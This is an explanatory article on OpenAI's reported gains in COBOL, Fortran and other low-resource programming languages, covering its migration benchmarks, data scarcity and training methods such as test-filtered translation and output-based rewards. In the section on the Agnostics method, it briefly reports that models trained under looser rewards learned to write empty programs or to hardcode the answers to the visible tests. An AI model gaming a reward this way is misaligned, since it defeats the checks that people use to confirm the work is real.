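# OpenAI's improvements to coding in low-resource programming languages, and its SQLite and COBOL migration tests

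## The October 2026 announcement and the models it concerns

A low-resource programming language has little public code and documentation for an AI model to learn from. AI models write Python and JavaScript well partly because so much code in both is available online. They have had far less COBOL or Fortran, although banks, weather services and governments depend on programs in those languages. On 19 October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported that its newest models had become much better at writing software in such languages and at moving old software from them to other languages.

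OpenAI announced the work in a research post, *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*, built around two tests. In MultiLangBench, a model writes a database engine compatible with SQLite from scratch in each of 20 languages. In the COBOL migration test, a model must rewrite existing COBOL programs in a modern language without changing their behaviour. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says its models can help banks migrate from old COBOL programs*, GPT-6 Astra passed 87.4% of the SQLite tests on average, compared with 26.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6.1 Sol reached 97.9% on the COBOL migration. IT之家's *OpenAI 增强 AI 模型攻克冷门编程语言，COBOL 迁移准确率飙至 97.9%* dates the post to 20 October, a day later than OpenAI does, probably because of time zones.

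COBOL dates from the late 1950s and is used to process business records. Fortran comes from the same decade and is used for scientific and engineering calculation. Visual Basic is Microsoft's 1990s language for building Windows desktop programs. SQLite is a small database engine that stores tables of data in a file and answers queries about them, and most phones and web browsers contain a copy. OpenAI's banner for the post also lists OCaml, a language with a small following that came out of French computer science research in the 1990s, so low-resource languages include some that are newer than the mainframe era.

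### Why OpenAI worked on these languages

In *学習リソースの少ないプログラミング言語におけるコーディング能力の向上* (2026), the Japanese edition of the post, OpenAI says that feedback from developers and enterprise customers guided the work. They had told the company that coding models often struggle with low-resource programming languages.

According to the same passage, the software is hard even for people to maintain because the documentation is often incomplete, the original developers have left, and important business rules may survive only in the code. Suppose a bank agreed during a merger to waive a fee for every account opened before a certain date. Forty years later, nobody remembers the agreement, and the only record of it is one conditional statement in a COBOL program. A programmer replacing that program has to treat the running program as the specification, because there is no written one. OpenAI concludes that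 anyone who fixes a bug or migrates the code to another language has to preserve the behaviour that the rest of the system relies on. Both of its tests therefore grade a new program by what it does when it runs.

OpenAI also cites the public importance of the old code, such as the Fortran programs that produce weather forecasts and analyse the safety of nuclear reactors. It suggests that more capable AI could help maintain and modernise such software.

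OpenAI also has a commercial interest in this work, as Exame's *OpenAI avança nos códigos antigos que ainda movem bancos* (2026) points out. Anthropic, its main rival, already promotes Claude Code, its coding tool, for analysing old programs, documenting their rules and helping to convert them to Java or Python. IBM, the traditional supplier of the machines that run COBOL, sells AI tools that explain and reorganise the code, and some of its modernisation options keep the COBOL in place. OpenAI wants a share of this market, and it designed both tests and ran them on its own models. Exame therefore does not treat the results as independent validation or as a guarantee of the same performance on a bank's systems.

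### Coding models, agents and benchmarks

A coding model is a large language model that people use for software work. It has learned from a huge body of text and code to continue a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On its own, it only produces text, and text that looks like a program may not run. For the 2023 article *I used ChatGPT to write the same routine*, a ZDNET writer asked ChatGPT for one routine in ten obscure languages, including COBOL and Fortran. The writer read the programs and judged that most looked right, but did not run any of them.

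A coding agent is a model that works in a loop with a computer. The model writes files and issues a command, such as one to compile them. The surrounding software, which developers call a harness, runs the command and returns the output to the model as text. If the compiler reports an error, the model revises the code and tries again. Once the code compiles, the model runs the tests and keeps revising until they pass or the budget runs out. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.

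Long jobs are harder to handle this way because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When the window fills up, the usual remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises the work so far and continues from the summary. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, acknowledges that each compaction can lose details such as why an earlier fix failed. Such losses would be a problem in a job like writing a database engine from scratch. With GPT-6 Astra, Codex gained an experimental alternative in which the model keeps notes from one window to the next and can search earlier windows for a requirement or a test result.

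Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model works through a problem before and while it answers. OpenAI's current models offer five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. More effort usually brings better answers, but it costs more because the customer pays for the extra tokens. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports results at different effort levels on the firm's Intelligence Index, a mixed set of tasks. The model took 3.6 minutes and $1.42 per task at low effort, and about 22 minutes and $6.24 at max. Its score rose from 43 at low to 52 at medium, 55 at high and 57 at max, so most of the improvement came between low and medium. A score is hard to interpret without its effort setting. The COBOL result of 97.9%, for example, came at a higher setting, and the same model got 86.6% at low effort.

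A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule, used to compare models. The scoring rule matters as much as the tasks, because a grader who reads code and finds it plausible, as ZDNET's author did, will miss a program that compiles but gives wrong answers. MultiLangBench runs the model's program and compares its output with that of the real SQLite. Exame describes this as a way to evaluate working software, not just how the code looks.

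OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra lists each model's best score at any effort level. OpenAI warns that its research set-up can give slightly different output from ChatGPT, which has different background instructions and tools.

### The models, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2

OpenAI's model names combine a generation number with a word for the model's place in the range. In the GPT-6 generation, Luna is the fast, cheap model, Sol is the middle one and Astra is the flagship. These tiers don't correspond exactly to those of the previous generation, GPT-5.6, which OpenAI previewed in June 2026 as Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI later compared its new flagship with GPT-5.6 Sol.

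| Model | Release | Place in the range | Scores reported from the October post | Where OpenAI offers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 (preview) | Frontier model before Astra | Both tests, as the baseline | API, Codex, ChatGPT Work; a slightly different version in ordinary chats (as of September) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Flagship | SQLite test | Paid ChatGPT plans, API, Microsoft Azure, Amazon Bedrock |
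| GPT-6 Luna | By October 2026 | Fast and cheap | SQLite test | API |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22 September 2026 | Middle | COBOL migration test | ChatGPT Work, Codex, API |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | Flagship and middle | None | ChatGPT Work, Codex, API |

Press reports of the COBOL test compare GPT-6.1 Sol with GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's launch material calls GPT-6 Sol its direct predecessor. Online Tech Tips (2026) noted this discrepancy and advised caution about which model had produced the low starting score. The label is probably correct, because GPT-5.6 Sol is a real model, Engadget names it as the baseline for the SQLite test in the same post, and IT之家 also gives it as the baseline for the COBOL test. The comparison skips GPT-6 Sol, so the reported jump covers a change of generation plus a later update, and the press figures do not show how much of it came from each.

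GPT-6.1 Sol has the best COBOL score even though it is the cheaper model. Its API price is $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of what GPT-6 Astra cost at launch. That difference would matter a good deal to an organisation with millions of lines to convert. OpenAI promises "near-Astra performance for complex work at a lower cost" in documentation quoted by Online Tech Tips.

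OpenAI released the GPT-6.2 models four weeks after the post. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports gains on professional, legal and scientific work, and on Cognition's coding benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0. Sol scored within half a percentage point of Astra on that benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost per task. Neither that article nor InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) gives a GPT-6.2 result on MultiLangBench or the COBOL migration test. The October scores are for the earlier models, and the newer ones may well do better. The new Astra is 20% cheaper per token than its predecessor, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, while Sol's prices have not changed.

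The availability of these models varies by product. ChatGPT Work is the part of ChatGPT for longer professional assignments, and the API lets a customer's own software send requests to a model, for which the customer pays by the token. Online Tech Tips found that GPT-6.1 Sol was not available in ordinary ChatGPT chats on 24 October. Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu subscribers were getting it in ChatGPT Work and Codex, though an administrator had to switch it on in Enterprise and Edu workspaces. OpenAI promised GPT-6 Astra to all Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users, again with Enterprise access off by default.

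InfoCity lists GPT-6.2 as available on the Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans, including ChatGPT Work and Codex, and through the API. IBTimes UK mentions only ChatGPT Work and the API. Neither account makes clear whether subscribers can choose GPT-6.2 in an ordinary chat. This hardly matters for legacy code, since migration needs an agent that can compile and run programs, so Codex and the API are the natural choices.

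### What OpenAI has disclosed about the method

OpenAI has published much more about its tests than about how the models came to do well on them. It opens the post by crediting "our latest model advances", which could refer to almost any cause. At the GPT-6 Astra launch it was only slightly more specific, crediting years of research and large investments in pre-training (in which a model learns from a great mass of text), reinforcement learning (in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward) and alignment. It also mentioned targeted training for professional settings, but it tied this to documents, spreadsheets and office workflows and did not mention COBOL.

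Engadget and IT之家 repeat the tests and scores from the October post, but neither describes a training method. They do not report how much code in these languages the models learned from, whether OpenAI licensed private code or generated artificial examples, or whether the models practised writing code in these languages, using compilers and tests to check it.

That leaves two explanations. OpenAI may have trained its models on these languages in particular, as the statement that customer feedback guided the work suggests. Or the models may have become better at programming in general, including in these languages. The launch figures for GPT-6 Astra offer some indirect evidence for the first explanation. Astra scored 74.1% on DeepSWE v1.1, a software engineering benchmark, against 72.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 53.3% against 47.5% on the main part of FrontierCode 1.1. These gains are much smaller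 than the rise of 60 percentage points on MultiLangBench, which suggests that OpenAI gave these languages special attention.

The inference is weak, though. Point gains on different benchmarks are not directly comparable, and a test that requires a whole working database engine can have something like a threshold, because a model that cannot get the core running fails nearly everything while a somewhat better one passes most of it. GPT-6 Astra also made big gains on tests with no obvious connection to old programming languages. On Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific work from the command line, it scored 64.6% against 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some targeted training seems likely, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the gain it explains.

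The code for MultiLangBench is on GitHub, according to Exame, so other researchers can inspect the test and try it on other models. OpenAI had not released the test cases or data for its COBOL migration test when Online Tech Tips checked in late October, so nobody else could rerun it.

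## What makes a programming language low-resource

*A Survey on LLM-based Code Generation for Low-Resource and Domain-Specific Programming Languages* (Joel, Wu and Fard, 2024) defines a low-resource programming language as one with little available online, and therefore little in the data used to train models. A bank may own millions of lines of COBOL, but that private code is not in the training data of a model that learned from public repositories. The definition sets no threshold, and researchers draw the line in very different places. The survey calls Rust and R low-resource, though both have far more public code than COBOL.

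The word "resource" also covers four things, and a language can be short of one but have plenty of the others. Public code shows a model how people write the language. Documentation supplies the grammar and the names of library functions, and a user can paste it into the prompt even if the model never saw it in training. Free compilers and runnable tests let a coding agent find its own mistakes. Programmers who know the language write new examples and can judge a model's output.

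### Counting the public code

Public code is the easiest of the four to count. In *A Taxonomy of Programming Languages for Code Generation*, Raihan, Newman and Zampieri (2026) merged seven public code collections of the kind developers use to train and test models. The two broadest, The Stack v2 and RefineCode, each cover more than 600 languages. The researchers removed exact duplicates, identified each file's language mainly by its extension, and reported token counts for 646 languages.

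The four tiers are based on a language's token count. High languages have at least 100 billion tokens, Medium 10 to 100 billion, Low 1 to 10 billion, and Scarce fewer than 1 billion. The 12 High languages have 74.6% of all the tokens, and Python alone has 20.2%. The 463 Scarce languages together have 1%.

| Language | Public files | Tokens listed (billions) | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 154,281,537 | 1,542.8 | High |
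| Java | 56,933,829 | 569.3 | High |
| R | 5,145,606 | 51.5 | Medium |
| Rust | 2,218,033 | 22.2 | Medium |
| Visual Basic .NET | 1,060,179 | 10.6 | Medium |
| Fortran (two entries combined) | 623,664 | 6.2 | Low |
| OCaml | 364,452 | 3.6 | Low |
| COBOL | 34,905 | 0.3 | Scarce |
| Idris | 22,068 | 0.2 | Scarce |
| Cangjie | Not listed | Not listed | None |

The collections contain about 4,400 Python files for every COBOL file. Fortran and OCaml have 10 to 20 times as many files as COBOL, so the supply varies widely even among the languages that OpenAI calls low-resource.

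Visual Basic is hard to classify under this scheme. OpenAI treats it as low-resource, but Raihan and colleagues put Visual Basic .NET in the Medium tier, along with Rust and R. Part of the difficulty is that the name covers more than one language. Microsoft released Visual Basic .NET in the early 2000s as the successor to the Visual Basic of the 1990s, and programs written in the older language generally don't compile in the newer one without changes. The taxonomy has no entry for the older version. It lists the dialect used in Microsoft Office separately as Low, and the scripting dialect as Scarce. A company with a desktop program from 1998 may therefore have a low-resource problem even though "Visual Basic" appears well-resourced.

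The token counts are also doubtful. The counts for Python (1,542.8 billion) and Java come to exactly 10,000 tokens per file, and those for COBOL, OCaml and Visual Basic .NET fit the same ratio after rounding. Real source files vary in length, so these look like file counts multiplied by a constant, although Raihan and colleagues describe running a tokenizer over every file. The total of 7.63 trillion tokens is too large. The three collections with a stated token count add up to 2.1 trillion, and the largest of the other four is one terabyte, so they cannot hold the missing 5.5 trillion.

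The tiers are still usable as a ranking by number of files, but they are unreliable near a boundary. Visual Basic .NET is 6% above the Medium threshold, so it would fall into Low if its files were slightly shorter than average. COBOL's tier is more certain, because its files would have to average nearly 29,000 tokens each to move it out of Scarce.

### What the count leaves out

Plenty of COBOL code exists, but little of it is public, and COBOL programmers are scarce. Engadget repeats OpenAI's figure that 40% of the world's banks still rely on COBOL systems, and adds that the people who maintain them are ageing out of the workforce. Exame cites a 2025 report in which the GAO, the US government's audit office, described trouble finding staff for old systems, including Treasury programs in COBOL and Assembly. The language has plenty of manuals and a free compiler, GnuCOBOL, but the compiler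 is usually not enough to run a bank's program, which tends to depend on the mainframe's databases and transaction software as well. Researchers can't download those.

Fortran has a free compiler too, and scientists still write it. OCaml has a free compiler, a good manual and a small but active professional community, so it is low-resource mainly because few people publish code in it. Idris, a research language, has fewer public files than COBOL, but its compiler is free and unusually strict. A programmer can state in a type what a function must guarantee, and the compiler will reject code that breaks the guarantee, which gives a coding agent more feedback than most languages do. The Visual Basic of the 1990s is lower-resource than its public code suggests, because its compiler is proprietary and runs only on Windows.

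Cangjie is almost the opposite of COBOL. Huawei released it in 2024 for writing apps on HarmonyOS, its operating system, which now runs on hundreds of millions of devices. Cangjie has an official manual, a current compiler and a company that wants more programmers to use it, but it is so new that little public code exists. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?*, collected Cangjie code from public repositories up to November 2025 and ended up with about 30,000 functions and 31,000 class definitions.

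Cosine, which sells AI coding tools, rates languages separately on three of these points: public data, the difficulty of checking a program, and the feasibility of paying experts to write examples. COBOL is alone in its scarcest tier, with Fortran and Visual Basic in the next. Although the scale comes from a vendor, it is more useful than a count of files for deciding what to do about a shortage. Someone can supply a missing manual in the prompt or install a compiler, but a shortage of programmers is harder to fix. It also limits checking, because the people who could write COBOL examples are the same people who would have to check the model's COBOL.

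### How large the gap has been

Systematic measurement across languages began with MultiPL-E in 2022. Most earlier benchmarks tested only Python. MultiPL-E translated two sets of short Python exercises, with their tests, into 18 other languages, so that differences in score would come from the language, not the task.

*Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to harder and newer problems from programming contests. For each problem, a model writes a complete program in one of 12 languages, and the program counts only if it passes every hidden test. The main comparison used only problems published between February and May 2025, to exclude any that the models might have seen in training. Across 24 openly available models, the average success rate was 48% in Python, about 44% in Java and C++, 33% to 39% in most of the others, and below 29% in Scala.

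All 12 languages in Multi-LCB are in the taxonomy's High or Medium tier, so its results show that performance gaps appear even among languages that are not low-resource. The size of the gap depends heavily on the model. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B solved 64% of the problems in Python and 3% in Rust, while GPT-OSS-120B solved 71% in both.

Some of the measured gap is unrelated to how well a model knows the language. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 29% in TypeScript and 6% in JavaScript, although TypeScript is essentially JavaScript with types added. A model that can solve a problem in TypeScript very probably knows enough to solve it in JavaScript. The likely cause is something like input handling or answer format, and Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that such failures can distort the comparison.

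*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) tested four models on the same exercises in nine languages, including two recent ones, Gleam and MoonBit, that barely appeared in the models' training data. On the hardest set of exercises, success rates ranged from 59% to 89% in Python and Java, and from 27% to 84% in R, Lua, Haskell, Julia and Racket. In Gleam and MoonBit, they were about 1% at best. Most failures in these two languages were syntax errors, which typically made up under 10% of failures in the older languages, though about 30% in Java.

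Two of those models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, have the same training cut-off of October 2023, but o3-mini reasons at length before it answers. On the hardest set, o3-mini scored 84% in Haskell and 89% in Python, compared with 54% and 78% for GPT-4o. Better reasoning seems to have helped more in the language the model had learned less well, though OpenAI may also have trained o3-mini on more code. It didn't help in Gleam, where both models scored below 1%. Apparently, a model needs to have learned some minimum amount of a language before reasoning can make up for the rest.

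Cheng and colleagues found similarly low scores in Cangjie. Their benchmark, CangjieBench, has 248 tasks translated by hand from Python; 164 require a single function and 84 a whole class. From a plain description, GPT-5 solved 4.8% of the tasks, and Kimi-K2, the best of the six models, solved 15.3%. Nearly all the failed programs did not compile, usually because the model had used features of Python, Rust, Java or Swift.

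All of these are short exercises. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) studied a larger task, more like OpenAI's database test. Between February and April 2026, Acher asked Claude Code and Codex to write chess engines in 17 languages. He gave them no advice on chess or program design, only error reports and requests to improve. They produced 34 engines, with at least one that worked in every language, even Brainfuck, a joke language with eight commands.

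The researchers then had most of the engines play the same opponents and rated them on the Elo scale, on which a player 400 points stronger should score about ten out of eleven possible points. They priced every session at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, so the costs can be compared with each other but are not the amounts actually billed. An engine in a mainstream language typically cost about $40 (range $2 to $115) and took a handful of prompts. Engines in COBOL or Brainfuck cost about $60 to $480 and took roughly 25 to 50 prompts.

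| Engine | Tier for public code | Cost | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java (Claude Code) | High | $2 | 2096 |
| Rust, translated from that Java engine (Codex) | Medium | $472 | 1922 |
| COBOL, translated from that Java engine (Codex) | Scarce | $344 | 1404 |
| COBOL, from scratch (Codex) | Scarce | $474 | 1365 |
| COBOL, from scratch (Claude Code) | Scarce | $182 | 1274 |
| Rocq (Claude Code) | Scarce | $1.50 | 1499 |
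| Lean (Codex) | Scarce | $175 | 1271 |
| SQL (Claude Code) | Medium | Not recorded | 523 |

Cost was only loosely related to the language. The strongest engine was one of the cheapest, and translating it into COBOL cost less than translating it into Rust. Acher and Jézéquel attribute most of the expense to how often an agent repeated the cycle of playing games, reading the results and changing the program. Agents tend to need more rounds when the language is awkward or the target is ambitious. Each language also has only one to three engines, and two Java engines differed by nearly 600 points, so a single pair of ratings proves little about the languages.

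Several of these numbers are old as of late 2026. The models in Multi-LCB and the Giagnorio experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and even the chess agents ran on models that have since been replaced. Models generally do worse in languages with less public code, though there are large exceptions, and this pattern will probably last longer than the exact percentages.

### Scarce data or an awkward language

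The exceptions matter because a model may do badly in a language for two reasons. It may not know the language well enough, or the language may make the job harder for anyone.

The best evidence for missing knowledge comes from Cangjie, a modern language with ordinary functions, local variables and lists that can grow, so its design shouldn't make short exercises difficult. When Cheng and colleagues added a 2,146-token summary of Cangjie's grammar to the prompt, GPT-5's success rate on the same tasks rose from 4.8% to 50.4%. Only the prompt had changed, so the gain of 46 percentage points came from knowledge that GPT-5 had lacked but could use once it was provided. Across the models, the largest group of remaining failures involved library functions that don't exist in Cangjie, which also reflects missing knowledge. With the grammar summary and ten attempts per task, GPT-5 solved 96% of the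 single-function tasks at least once. As an agent in Codex, with access to the manual and the compiler, it solved 67% of all the tasks in one run.

Exposure to a similar language can help or hurt a model. Giagnorio and colleagues found that models mostly did better in Lua than in R, although R has almost twice as many repositories on GitHub. They suggest that Lua's resemblance to Python may be the reason. But when Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-5 on Cangjie, its success rate fell from 50.4% to 37.9% after they added a correct Python solution to the grammar summary. GPT-5 copied Python conventions that the Cangjie compiler rejects. A similar problem could occur in migration, where the model always receives the old program as input.

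COBOL differs in being awkward as well as scarce. Silicon's *Quel LLM pour coder en cobol ?* describes COBOLEval, a 2024 benchmark for which an American start-up translated 146 short Python exercises into COBOL. The translators had to use whole subprograms where Python has functions. They also had to cap the length of every list and piece of text at 100, because COBOL fixes such sizes in advance. *Evaluating LLMs on COBOL*, the start-up's own account, explains that each variable's declaration states how many characters the variable occupies.

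COBOL's layout is also hard for a model that writes from top to bottom. A COBOL program must declare every variable in a section above the instructions that use it, whereas a Python program can introduce one where it is needed. A model that writes a COBOL file in one go must therefore foresee each counter and temporary value. Column positions also matter in traditional COBOL. An asterisk in column 7 marks a comment, instructions start in column 8 or 12 depending on their kind, and the compiler ignores anything after column 72. Unlike a model with only one attempt, an agent can add a declaration or shift a line when the compiler reports an error, so these features should slow it down more than they make its final code incorrect.

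GPT-4 solved 8.9% of COBOLEval, similar to GPT-5's result on Cangjie, but the failures were different. Almost any Cangjie program that compiled also passed its tests, whereas 48% of GPT-4's COBOL programs compiled and most of those gave wrong answers. This doesn't prove that the language caused the failures, since a nearly empty program can compile, but it does mean that a summary of the grammar would probably have helped less than it did with Cangjie.

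The chess engines add evidence that the language itself matters. SQL has about 57 times as many public files as Rocq, a language for writing mathematical proofs that the taxonomy lists under its former name, Coq. Yet the Rocq engine was almost 1,000 points stronger than the SQL engine. SQL is made for querying tables, so searching through chess positions in it is slow and clumsy however well a model writes it, while the Rocq engine was converted to OCaml and ran as an ordinary program. The two translations from Java are further evidence. Codex started from the same design both times, but the COBOL version was about 520 points weaker than the Rust version, a gap at which it should score about 5% against the Rust version.

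A slow program searches fewer moves in the time allowed, so some of that difference reflects the speed of COBOL programs rather than the quality of Codex's work. Codex may also have written worse COBOL than Rust because its training data contained less COBOL. Acher and Jézéquel state that their design cannot separate the effect of a language from that of a model's familiarity with it.

Weak libraries leave more code to write. In an early Rust attempt, Codex imported a chess library to handle the board and the legal moves. The researchers treated this as cheating and ran Rust again from scratch, but in normal work it would have been good practice. COBOL offers much less to import. More training data would not supply a missing library, and its absence is not a fault in the language's design.

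A controlled experiment could separate the effect of a language's unfamiliarity from that of its restrictions. Researchers could change only Python's keywords and punctuation and build a compiler to match. The new language could do everything Python can, so any fall in a model's score would come from unfamiliarity. They could also keep Python's appearance but forbid local variables and growable lists, in which case most of the fall would come from the restrictions. For COBOL itself, the practical method is to train one model on increasing amounts of COBOL and see where its score levels off. COBOLEval's makers did a limited version of this by training the open model Code Llama for COBOL. Their version solved 10.3% of the exercises, against 2.1% for the original, so the extra training helped a good deal but left about 90% unsolved.

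Comparing existing languages takes less work. COBOL was still the hardest of the 20 languages for GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's SQLite test, according to Engadget. Either a shortage of public code or COBOL's fixed sizes and column rules could explain that. Idris is a better comparison for COBOL than Python is, because it has even less public code and no such fixed sizes or column rules. If a model writes Idris much better than COBOL, a shortage of public code can't be the main reason COBOL is hard for it.

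## How a model learns a language with little public code

Training a model for longer on the code that exists does little good, though it is the simplest response to a shortage of training data. Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2023) tried it in *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs*, using StarCoderBase, an open coding model whose training data is public. They gave separate copies of a small version extra passes over the public code in Lua, OCaml and Scheme, with Scheme standing in for its descendant Racket. The OCaml and Racket scores barely rose, and the Lua score fell. The model had already trained on this code, so it presumably had little left to learn from it.

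Models that perform poorly in a programming language can't reliably write their own training examples in it. When researchers gave StarCoderBase five hand-written Racket functions and asked for five more, four of the new ones had bugs.

Researchers have had more success with four other methods. They translate tested code from a well-resourced language, reward the model when its programs give the right output, put examples and documentation in the prompt, or show the model its compiler errors as it works. Only the first two change the model itself, through further training.

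### Translating tested Python functions

Cassano and colleagues' translation method, MultiPL-T, uses tests to pick out the good translations from a much larger number of bad ones, so the translating model doesn't have to be good at the target language.

The researchers began with 22.3 million Python functions from The Stack, a large collection of public code. They kept the functions that came with a written description, passed an automatic check for type errors, used only Python's standard library and looked finished, which left 432,361. StarCoder, a version of the model specialised in Python, then wrote tests for each. A test might check that sorting the list 3, 1, 2 gives 1, 2, 3. The researchers ran the tests on the original Python and discarded any that failed, along with any function whose tests ran less than 90% of its lines, which left 133,168 functions.

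StarCoderBase next translated every function into the target language 50 times, or 100 times for OCaml, where it failed more often. A rule-based compiler translated the tests, so the model could not introduce errors into them. The researchers kept the translations that passed all their tests and removed near-duplicates, which left between 37,592 functions (in R) and 48,194 (in Lua) for each language. Finally, they fine-tuned a copy of the model for each language, meaning they trained it further on this smaller, more specialised set of functions.

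The table shows the percentage of MultiPL-E exercises that each of two models solved on the first attempt. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Language | StarCoderBase-15B, before | StarCoderBase-15B, after | Code Llama 70B, before | Code Llama 70B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCaml | 6.9 | 19.9 | 23.2 | 29.3 |
| Racket | 11.8 | 21.0 | 21.9 | 33.1 |
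| R | 10.2 | 17.3 | 23.0 | 28.5 |
| Julia | 21.1 | 35.2 | 41.9 | 44.5 |
| Lua | 26.6 | 31.0 | 41.7 | 44.9 |

The researchers tested each copy after every pass through the data and reported its best score. This makes the results look slightly better than they are, but every score rose. Code Llama 70B improved after training on data from a model about a fifth of its size, so the data was evidently better than the model that generated it.

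The tests made that possible. When the researchers fine-tuned StarCoderBase-15B on untested Racket translations, its score fell from 11.8% to 11.6%. They also trained the small version of the model on the Python originals, and its Python score went from 15.1% to 15.0%. The functions helped only after they were translated into a language where the model had seen little code.

Including the original Python in the translation prompt helped in some languages. In a trial with 1,000 functions and 50 attempts at each, it raised the share that the model translated correctly at least once from 35% to 57% in Racket and from 51% to 69% in Lua. In OCaml the share fell slightly, from 26% to 24%. OCaml is less like Python, and the model may have copied Python habits, as GPT-5 did when it wrote Cangjie.

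Translated training data can also affect style. Two experienced Racket teachers graded 35 programs the model wrote before fine-tuning and 35 it wrote after, without knowing which were which. The average mark fell from 89.5% to 85.2%, partly because the fine-tuned model wrote loops where a Racket programmer would use recursion. The training examples were all standalone functions. On 14 new problems that involved helper functions, custom types or outside libraries, the fine-tuned OCaml version of StarCoderBase-15B did worse than the original (43% against 51%), though the Racket version did much better.

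The project took about 550 days of computing time on a single high-end graphics chip, most of it to generate the data. Anyone can reuse that data to train other models. But each new language needs its own test translator, and COBOL's fixed data sizes would make one hard to write. The model must also sometimes produce a correct translation. Cassano and colleagues doubt that the method would work unchanged for a language the model has never seen.

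### Rewarding programs for correct output

A verifiable reward is a reinforcement learning reward that software computes, for example by running the model's code against tests. It suits low-resource languages because nobody has to write a correct solution for the model to imitate.

Most collections of programming exercises test Python functions directly, so each new language needs new tests. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by checking only what a complete program prints for a given input. The same problems and checker then work for almost any language.

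One example begins as a request for a Python function that identifies non-prime numbers, with tests that require it to return False for 2 and True for 10. A language model rewrites the exercise to ask for a program that reads a whole number and prints "True" if the number is not prime and "False" if it is. The tests become pairs of input and expected output text, with "2" paired with "False" and "10" with "True". Neither the exercise nor the tests now depend on Python.

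To use the exercise for R, a researcher writes a short configuration file containing the commands that install R and run a program, plus a note that goes before every problem. R has several ways to read input, but only one works everywhere, so the note shows the model that one. The model receives the note and the problem and writes 32 programs. The software runs each program on all the inputs and gives it a reward of 1 if every output is correct and the program finishes in time, and 0 otherwise.

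The training algorithm, called GRPO, then compares each program with the others in its group:

advantage = (the program's reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 2 of the 32 programs are correct, the average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so each correct program has an advantage of about +3.9 and each incorrect one about −0.26. Training then makes the model more likely to write the two correct programs and slightly less likely to write the other 30. If all 32 programs fail, every reward is the same and the model learns nothing from that problem.

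Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues chose the all-or-nothing reward deliberately. They also tried rewarding programs that ran without errors but gave wrong answers, and models learned to write empty programs. When they based the reward only on the tests shown in the problem, models learned to write the answers to those tests directly into the code.

For their main experiment, the researchers trained two sizes of the open model Qwen 3 on 5,369 programming-contest problems, with a separate copy for each language. They then tested the copies on 499 other contest problems. The table gives the percentage each copy solved at the first attempt, along with results for a much larger model that did not receive this training.

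| Language | Qwen 3 4B, before | Qwen 3 4B, after | Qwen 3 8B, after | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lua | 11 | 23 | 25 | 25 |
| Julia | 10 | 22 | 25 | 22 |
| R | 10 | 15 | 19 | 13 |
| OCaml | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Fortran | 0 | 15 | 17 | 3 |

The Fortran result is the most relevant to OpenAI's announcement, because the small model's score rose from almost nothing to more than double the 6% of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The model needed some help to get started, so the researchers collected several of its faulty Fortran programs, asked OpenAI's o3 what the programmer was misunderstanding, and put o3's advice in the training prompt. They left the advice out of the final test, so the model had to rely on what it had learned.

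The model could start learning from a very low success rate. The original Qwen 3 4B wrote 158 correct Fortran programs in roughly 172,000 attempts, a rate of 0.09%, so at most 158 of the 5,369 problems could have given it anything to learn from at first. During training it wrote about 11,400 correct programs, or 6.64% of its attempts, because each success made later ones more likely. Filtering the original model's attempts once and training on the correct ones, as MultiPL-T does, would have provided only those 158 programs.

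They also trained the model on 1,987 Fortran solutions written by Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning. After this training, it solved only 3% of the Fortran test problems. This training set covered fewer problems, so the comparison is not entirely fair, but it shows how hard it is to learn from a teacher that is also weak in the language. Sonnet 4 solved 12% of the test problems with extended reasoning.

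Much of what the model learned was basic knowledge of the language. In a sample of OCaml programs, the share with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%. Logic errors rose from 18% to 25%, probably because they are easier to spot in a program that is otherwise correct.

The method did not improve two smaller models, Qwen 3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, perhaps because the contest problems were too hard for them. The largest model in the experiments had 8 billion parameters, so the results are not direct evidence about models the size of OpenAI's. The exercises were also easy to check because each had one correct answer in plain text. A Visual Basic program with windows and buttons, or a COBOL program that depends on a mainframe database, would need a much more elaborate testing environment. Because the reward depends only on output,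 an unreadable program gets the same reward as a clear one.

### Putting examples and documentation in the prompt

A company that uses a closed model usually can't retrain it, but it can change the prompt. In *Enhancing Code Generation for Low-Resource Languages*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2025) compared changing the prompt with fine-tuning, using six models and two languages, R and Racket. They tried three additions to the prompt: two solved exercises in the target language, the same two with their Python equivalents, and a list of rules for converting Python into the target language. They fine-tuned the models on data released by Cassano and colleagues, in some runs after extra training on translation from Python.

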